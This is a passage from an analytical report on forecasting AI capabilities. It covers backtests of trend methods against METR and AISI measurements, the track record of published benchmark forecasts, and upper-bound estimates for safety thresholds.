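A forecaster can still estimate how often such changes happen. There have been three in about six years: Chinchilla in 2022, reasoning models in 2024 and the acceleration at Anthropic from late 2025. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is about 22% (1 − *e*<sup>−0.25</sup>). Three events are a very small sample, and which changes to count is debatable. But a developer that extends its old curve without allowing for such changes in effect assumes that the chance is zero.

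## Backtesting forecasting methods against later models

A forecaster can't know when the next regime change will come, but can use a backtest to find out how accurate a method's forecasts would have been through earlier ones. This means fitting the method only to data from before some past date and scoring its forecasts on what came afterwards. The developer in the hacking example looked up the errors of twenty earlier forecasts, which in practice it would get from a backtest.

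### The procedure

A fair backtest goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a cutoff date in the past and discard everything that became public after it.
2. Fix the method, including which models it uses and how it treats odd results.
3. Record a forecast for a stated later date, with an interval and the exact test that will settle it.
4. Compare the forecast with the later scores. Note the size and direction of the error, and whether the score fell inside the interval.
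5. Score a naive rule in the same way, such as "the best score won't change" or "last year's gain will repeat".
6. Start again from several other cutoff dates.

The time between a backtest's data cutoff and the outcome it forecasts should match the lead time the decision requires. If safeguards take nine months to build, small errors on two-month forecasts offer little reassurance. A backtest should also compare the method with a naive rule, because AI scores have risen so steadily that almost any upward trend line looks accurate. The method deserves credit only for how much it improves on that rule.

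Measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, requires many outcomes. A method whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting five out of five (0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.17). Adding cutoff dates helps less than it seems to, because forecasts made close together can miss for the same reason. The release of the first reasoning models would have affected forecasts from both January 2024 and March 2024, so two misses would be little more evidence than one.

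### How later knowledge leaks in

The easiest mistake in backtesting is to choose the method after seeing the outcomes. If someone tries six methods on the same past data and reports the smallest error, that error is small partly by luck. The forecaster can avoid this by using early cutoffs to choose the method and a later one to test it.

Benchmark revisions can bias a backtest and are hard to notice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and updated 53. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A backtest of a 2025 forecast that uses the revised figures therefore relies on a steeper trend than forecasters could have seen at the time.

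Scores can also appear long after a model is released. According to the update log on its results page, METR added Gemini 3 Pro's horizon on 3 February 2026, although Google had released the model the previous November. A backtest with a cutoff of 1 January 2026 must exclude that horizon, but filtering the data by release date would include it. Some models never receive a score. METR warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement.

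*AI forecasting in 2026* describes the same problem in research that tests language models as forecasters. It casts doubt on claims that these models match the best human forecasters, because the tests use questions whose answers were already known, and many of the researchers admit to leaks.

A later model isn't always a harder test of a forecasting method. Meta released Llama 3.2 1B more than a year after Llama 2 70B but trained it with about a sixteenth of the compute, so predicting its scores from earlier models is interpolation. A safety forecaster should score the method on models trained with more compute than the earlier ones.

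### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful public backtests, and their data include both of those Llama models. They compared six ways of predicting the best score that any model would reach on a benchmark.

Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score directly to training compute or to release date. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. One measure is the first principal component of several benchmark scores, a kind of measure Ruan and colleagues also used. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the answer they prefer from two models.

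Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored only the models that set a new best result. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses:

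| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date, which reflects better training recipes as well as more compute. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating. Since they didn't choose the method just for scoring best, luck probably inflates its backtest result less than it otherwise might have.

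Later information still leaks into the backtest in other ways. The benchmark scores come from a leaderboard that dates from 2024, but the oldest models came out in early 2023, so nobody could have made the earliest forecasts at the time. Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool, so adding later models can change earlier models' ratings. Some scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scores 38%. This is more likely a scoring fault than a loss of ability, and correcting it would change the measured forecast errors.

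The comparison also doesn't include a naive rule as a baseline, and the test periods were short. Pimpale and colleagues say that some lasted only two months, which leaves little evidence about how the method performs over longer periods. They then used the method to forecast almost a year ahead on a different kind of task.

### What the agents scored

The forecasts, which came out in February 2025, were for agents in January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues gave two figures for some benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecast assumed a simple set of tools and little tuning, and the high-elicitation forecast assumed the best setup that anyone had reported. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software, the figures were 54% and 87%. (The paper's introduction has 55% and 85%, which is one reason to record a forecast in a single place.)

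Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025, so the high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. That error is within the method's usual range in the backtest and smaller than the error from assuming no change. A no-change forecast would have been almost 19 points too low if it started from the 62.2% that the best public setup with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached, and 9 points too low if it started from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

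Nobody can score the 54% low-elicitation forecast in the same way, because it is about how later models would perform with the researchers' own simple tools and a cap of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. To score it, someone would have to run the newer models in that setup. A low-elicitation forecast is almost untestable without a plan to do this.

The result for SWE-bench Verified became harder to interpret in February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. But the audit also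 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a finding that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to merge into the real software.

Because these flaws bias the results in different directions, the 6-point miss is weak evidence that software ability grew more slowly than the method predicted. A forecaster who lowered the next forecast because of the miss might be correcting for a fault in the benchmark.

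The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, was too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety forecast. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for the end of 2025, where 1 is the level of a human expert, but Epoch AI gives the result as 1.13. The highest score in their data was 0.51, so they predicted only about a third of the actual rise. The error was 24% of the 1.67 ceiling they assumed, compared with a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. This comparison is a little unfair, because they fitted the forecast to scores from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation, while 1.13 is the best result anyone reported. The reported scores also vary in quality. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that the best score at one point covered only five of the seven problems and was read off a graph by eye.

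They also forecast when RE-Bench scores would reach 1. Their central estimate of December 2026 was a year or more too late, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. This would count as a success when measuring coverage, but an interval of nearly eight years is not much use for planning. A backtest should therefore report interval width as well as coverage.

Cybench is the most relevant of the three benchmarks for safety. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes it as 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% and 66%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than survey respondents' combined forecast. The 66% forecast may therefore have been too low as well, but the survey result can't confirm this because it concerns a separate forecast.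 Gaps in reporting also make Cybench hard to use for any backtest. When *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* appeared, OpenAI's o3 had no public Cybench score, although it had scored 58% on OpenAI's own hacking tests, up from 23% for o1.

### A cutoff just before reasoning models

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too cautious because they had fitted it almost entirely to models that predate the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues tested how the arrival of reasoning models affects a forecast. They extended the September 2024 trend on their single scale of general capability and compared it with the following year's models. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues judged that the trend underestimated these models only slightly.

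They deliberately chose a cutoff close to the worst possible one, so the backtest is a useful stress test but doesn't measure the method's typical error. Measuring that would also require cutoffs from quieter periods.

A rougher calculation from their figures gives a larger forecasting error. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81. The frontier had been rising by 0.352 units a year before the bend in April 2024, and at that rate it would have reached 2.21 by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a gap of 0.44 would raise a score from 50% to 79%. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had already reached 2.16 in September 2024, close to the level this trend projected for almost a year later.

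The rougher calculation also uses information from after the forecast date, which makes the error larger. A forecaster in September 2024 wouldn't have known about the bend and would probably have drawn one line through all the models so far, including recent ones from the period of faster progress. That line would have been steeper and the error smaller. Because the error in a backtest can depend on a choice as small as where the line starts, the forecaster has to fix such choices beforehand.

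Ho and colleagues have also published a forecast that can be tested against later models. If the frontier continues to rise by 0.55 units a year, it would reach a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Anyone checking the forecast will need a copy of the original scale, because adding benchmarks changes the estimates for old models.

### One backtest by hand

The task-horizon trend is simple enough to test with a calculator. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's Time Horizon 1.1 gives it a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The forecast for that date is:

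horizon = 60 minutes × 2<sup>346/*d*</sup>

Here *d* is the doubling time in days. METR's original trend has a doubling time of about seven months (roughly 207 days), which gives 1.67 doublings and a forecast of 3.2 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours. The table adds three faster rates. Its last column repeats the calculation starting from each end of the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes).

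| Doubling time | Data behind it | Published | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models since 2019 | March 2025 | 3.2 hours | 1.7 to 5.6 |
| 118 days | Models since 2024 | March 2025 | 7.6 hours | 4.1 to 13.5 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | January 2026 | 6.2 hours | 3.3 to 11.0 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | January 2026 | 14.8 hours | 7.9 to 26.1 |

The 89-day rate comes closest to 12 hours, but nobody had it in February 2025. METR calculated it from models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out during the very period that the forecast covers. The same goes for the 131 days. A forecaster at the time could have used the 118 days, which Cotra recalls from METR's original paper, though METR had only a handful of models to base it on. (Strictly, even the starting point is a leak. Under the task suite of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56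 minutes.)

The measured outcome is uncertain too. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which just overlaps the range for the seven-month trend. Cotra notes that METR first put the central figure at about 14.5 hours, on 20 February 2026, and lowered it to 12 on 3 March after correcting its fitting software. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) attributes the error to a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Using only the private tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes. The 89-day rate looks almost perfect if the outcome is 14.5 hours, and the 118-day rate does if it is 7 hours 11 minutes, so the choice of figure decides which method is more accurate.

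The seven-month trend's forecast is lower than all three. It would reach 12 hours in March 2027, about 13 months late, and 7 hours 11 minutes about 8 months late. A developer that relied on it and needed nine months to build safeguards would have lost most or all of its warning time. The trend was still far more accurate than a forecast of no change, which predicts 1 hour.

One starting date isn't enough, and two models in between allow the test to be split into three shorter ones:

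| From | To | Days | 207 days | 131 days | 89 days | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 164 | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 5.1 hours | 6.4 hours | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 6.8 hours | 7.8 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

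The seven-month trend was about right for Opus 4.5 and too low for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The 89-day rate was right for GPT-5, too high for Opus 4.5 and too low for Opus 4.6. Of the nine forecasts, only the 1.7 hours for GPT-5 falls outside the interval of the measurement it predicts. The intervals are so wide that a poor method can pass this test. The figures in the first two rows date from January, before the correction.

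Only the last row is a fair test of the 131-day and 89-day rates, because METR published both on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The 131-day rate gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.5, and the 89-day rate gave one that was too low by a factor of 1.3.

### A trend in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures task horizons for hacking, so a backtest using its data is closer to the developer's cyber threshold. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

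AISI uses 80% reliability instead of 50% and gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. It says this understates what the models can do. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI also says that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction", but a safety team might easily have used it as one. Suppose a developer in September 2025 had a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% horizon AISI puts at 16 minutes, and had set its threshold at completing eight-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching that threshold would take 4.9 doublings, or more than three years at 8 months per doubling and almost two years at 4.7 months. By May 2026, about eight months later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview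 had completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

This comparison is crude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend line, which would make the forecast look worse than it was. The comparison also uses only six tasks, and a model able to do only 61% of such tasks would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing all six. Even so, no plausible adjustment closes the gap between two years and eight months, and both estimates were wrong in the dangerous direction.

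AISI had checked that its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months didn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range doesn't capture the uncertainty of a forecast, because the next two models were far above the trend line for every value in it.

A trend in general capabilities would have given no better warning. AISI calculates that METR's software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, which falls only to 4.0 months when Mythos Preview is included. Measurements near the top of both the software and hacking suites are unreliable, so this doesn't prove that hacking ability jumped while software ability stayed on trend. But a developer with a cyber threshold should backtest on hacking tasks if it can.

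A backtest also needs a rule for which versions of a model to count. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A backtest that scores only the first version of each release would have missed that improvement, even though the developer's threshold applies to every version the developer holds.

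## How published forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

People have published forecasts of AI capabilities in contests, surveys and essays. Unlike a backtest, which shows what a method would have forecast, these forecasts can't be adjusted after the outcome is known. The forecasters could also combine trends with judgment and inside knowledge, which is probably closer to how a developer would forecast its next model.

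Comparing published forecasts with outcomes can reveal two faults, bias and poor calibration. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain about nine outcomes in ten. Suppose one developer's forecasts are always 5 points too low, with intervals of 10 points either side. The intervals contain every outcome despite the bias, which the developer can fix by adding 5 points to each forecast. Another developer uses the same intervals but misses by 15 points, too high half the time and too low the other half. These forecasts have no overall bias, but their intervals never contain the outcome. The second developer needs wider intervals, since adding a constant wouldn't help.

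### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created a benchmark of competition mathematics problems called MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Each benchmark question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results:

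| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3%, far in the upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68%, far in the upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher, within the expected range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower, within the expected range |

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model and appeared on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast now widely cited as an underestimate would have been nearly 6 points too high.

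Carelessness alone doesn't explain the forecasters' errors, since others also expected slow progress on MATH. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, separately gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind crowd was too optimistic about MATH.

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again much too low on MMLU. Steinhardt points out that two good forecasts are a very small sample.

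The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, had 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
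|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the low AI forecasts don't seem to come from general pessimism about technology.

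An analysis of a prize tournament on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### A closer set of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior people with some experience in AI. They expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results Epoch AI reports. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

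| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

This is a much better record than the 2021 contest's, with two forecasts almost exactly right and one too high. But the largest error was on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, where the forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of the error was about what companies would publish rather than what their models could do.

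The figures are also less exact than they look. The organisers updated some of the starting scores to include OpenAI's o3 several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents worked from lower scores. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then most AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, a development the scenario puts a year away would take about 18 months.

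The scenario's least accurate capability forecast was for SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% depends on several choices in the grading. The writers averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they thought those would otherwise count for too much. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The task-horizon forecast can be graded in two ways. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the writers' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

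A later grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that events have caught up with the scenario, because the update dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were far off. The largest remaining error was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which the update counts as a miss.

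Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030. The scenario was never meant as anyone's forecast interval, so the slower pace of actual progress is evidence that it was too fast, but not that its writers were badly calibrated.

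Other forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In August, ryan_greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Some of this movement has since reversed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. These revisions show that the forecasts are unstable, but it won't be clear which version was wrong until the date passes or the event happens.

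### Forecasts for 2026, judged early

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The best model had solved none of these problems when the benchmark came out, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025). The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

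The 33% score is noisy because it comes from a small test. According to a reader's comment on the page, it represents 5 problems solved out of 15, and the previous leaders had solved one each, though not all the same one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve at least 5 out of 15 about 5% of the time, and with many models tested, one of them may well score that high by luck. The forecast was still too low under the question's rules, which count the best reported score.

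In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% task horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That already exceeded the public's median, and for the experts' median to be right, the longest horizon would have to grow by only 10% more in the almost eight months left in the year.

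The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at METR's original seven-month doubling time. The experts may expect a slowdown, but it would have to be large. The forecasts may also be difficult to check, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure models much stronger than Mythos Preview.

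Cotra decided even sooner that one of her own forecasts was too low. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Her forecast then implied only one more doubling in ten months, slower than the trend at any time since 2019. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours, far above her original 80th percentile. She had forecast well before, coming third in the AI Digest survey. Her revision is still a forecast, and she doubts that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long.

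The forecasts that were judged early all turned out to be too low. Because the best score on a benchmark only goes up, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong within weeks, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Anyone who reviews forecasts before their deadlines will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias.

### How often outcomes fell outside the intervals

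Steinhardt's two reviews compare the Hypermind crowd's forecasts with six results, four in 2022 and two in 2023. Three results were so far above the forecasts that they would have fallen outside a 90% interval. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the six results independent, the chance of at least three falling outside their 90% intervals would have been about 1.6%.

The website contributed to the problem by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have included the result without this limit, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also found that most beginners make their 95% intervals too narrow. His own ranges in 2022 were wide enough to include both results comfortably.

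In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, three of the four AI outcomes were above the superforecasters' 80% interval, and one was above the experts'. This assumes that the published figures give the chance of a result at least as high as the one that occurred, so a figure below 10% puts the result above the interval. On this reading, both groups' forecasts were biased low, but the experts' were better calibrated.

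Most other forecasts can't be checked for calibration because only their medians were published. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its yearly predictions since 2018, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gave no probabilities, so a hit rate of 48% could be good or bad, depending on how unlikely the events were. Many of the misses came true late. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model, which hadn't happened a year later but has since.

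### Benchmark scores and real effects

Safety teams want to know what people will be able to do with a model, but forecasters have predicted this less reliably than benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

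The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which is close to asking when a model will cross a capability threshold. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI explains that many respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts with such weapons, and adds that a separate study found superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this kind of help.

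AI's real-world effects have sometimes fallen short of forecasts. The AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up AI software research less than its scenario had predicted, mainly because the writers had overestimated the initial speed-up. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In 2025, scores on the RE-Bench benchmark rose almost exactly as forecasters had expected, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most research.

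### How many independent tests there are

The forecasts above cover twelve benchmarks or competitions that have results, but these provide far less evidence than twelve independent results would, because the same few advances determined many of them. For instance, GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU and, after further training, on MATH. Reasoning models then raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together.

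Correlation between questions greatly affects how to judge the superforecasters' four AI forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 3 in 100,000 (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), which would be overwhelming evidence of a fault in the forecasts. If a single cause, such as generally faster progress, drives all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That is still a bad result, but it should count as roughly one surprise rather than four separate ones.

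Correlation between the answers to different questions can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone forecasting American politics who guesses the winner of the next presidential election and bases every other answer on that guess. Half the time, this produces an excellent score over many questions. Similarly, a forecaster who assumed fast AI progress in all their 2021 forecasts would have looked highly skilled by 2023 because that one assumption was correct.

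It is perhaps fairer to count rounds of forecasting, each covering a different period. There have been about four: the 2021 contest, the forecasts of 2022, those for 2025 and the panel forecasts for 2026. Outcomes were mostly above the forecasts in three of them. The round for 2025 was mixed, as the survey was often slightly low and *AI 2027* was too high. If forecasters had no bias, outcomes would still be mostly above the forecasts in at least three of four rounds about 31% of the time. The sizes of the misses are stronger evidence of bias than their number, but the largest miss depended on a single day.

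The choice of questions may further exaggerate the bias. Researchers tend to build benchmarks that current models fail, so scores have more room to rise above a forecast than to fall below it. People also mention the MATH forecast far more often than the adversarial CIFAR-10 forecast, where progress was slower than expected.

### Whether to correct the next forecast

This record doesn't establish whether developers should adjust forecast gains upward (multiplying them by 1.5, for example), downward or not at all. The ratio of actual to forecast gain can be calculated for the eight forecasts with a known starting score. It ranges from 0.2 for the SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027* to 7.5 for the 2022 forecast for MATH. The other six forecasts are the five from the AI Digest survey and the panel's for LiveCodeBench Pro. The geometric mean of the eight ratios is 1.3, but its 95% interval runs from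 about 0.5 to 3.3, even if all eight are treated as independent.

Suppose the developer's last model scored 40% on the hacking tasks and the developer's central estimate for the next model is 50%. Applying the average ratio would raise that estimate to 53%. The ratio for Cybench, the most similar benchmark, would raise it to 57%, and the ratio for LiveCodeBench Pro would raise it to 76%, well over the 60% threshold. The MATH ratio would raise it to 115%, which is impossible. The adjusted estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which past forecast the developer thinks its own resembles.

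A single multiplier can also hide which assumption caused the error. In 2020, Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system able to transform the economy. Scott Alexander later judged her estimates of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate, in a review quoted in a comment on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements. Correcting that assumption would improve the next forecast far more than moving the final date.

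Forecasters also learn from their misses, so correcting a new forecast for old errors may repeat an adjustment they have already made. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 needed almost no correction. For a developer, the most relevant record would be its own past forecasts on its own hacking tasks, with their intervals, including the forecasts that turned out too high.

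## Forecasting an upper bound instead of a central estimate

Suppose the developer has kept such a record of twenty forecasts for its own hacking tasks. The errors average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 5 points. The developer's central estimate for the next model is still 50%, and its threshold is still 60%. It can calculate several upper limits from these errors, and they don't all lead to the same decision.

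### Three upper limits from one record

A confidence interval covers the uncertainty in an average or a trend. Forecasters mostly publish this kind of interval for doubling times. A prediction interval covers the next result, so it also has to allow for the scatter of individual models around the trend. A tolerance bound should lie above a stated share of all future results with a stated confidence, so it has to allow for the chance that past errors happened to be unusually small.

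| Upper limit | What should lie below it | With 20 past errors | With 200 past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | The average score for models with this forecast | 51.9% | 50.6% |
| 95% prediction | The next model's score | 58.9% | 58.3% |
| 95/95 tolerance | 95% of such scores, with 95% confidence | 62.0% | 59.2% |

These figures assume independent errors that follow a bell curve. As the record grows, the confidence limit falls towards 50%. The other two approach 58.2%, because the next forecast could still miss even if the developer knew exactly how large its method's errors tend to be.

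A developer that used the confidence limit would think it had a margin of 8 points when it had about 1. The FDA's threshold test has the same weakness. The prediction limit suits a single decision. If the developer plans to reuse the same bound for years, the tolerance limit is safer, because one lucky record would otherwise make all of its bounds too low.

### A boundary that few models exceed

A forecaster can also fit the upper bound directly, instead of adding a margin to a central estimate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin, Syrgkanis and Kakade, does this for benchmark scores. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that only 2% of post-trained models should exceed (the 0.98 quantile), and call the resulting curve a capability boundary:

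*q*(*z*) = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *L*σ(*a* + β*z*)

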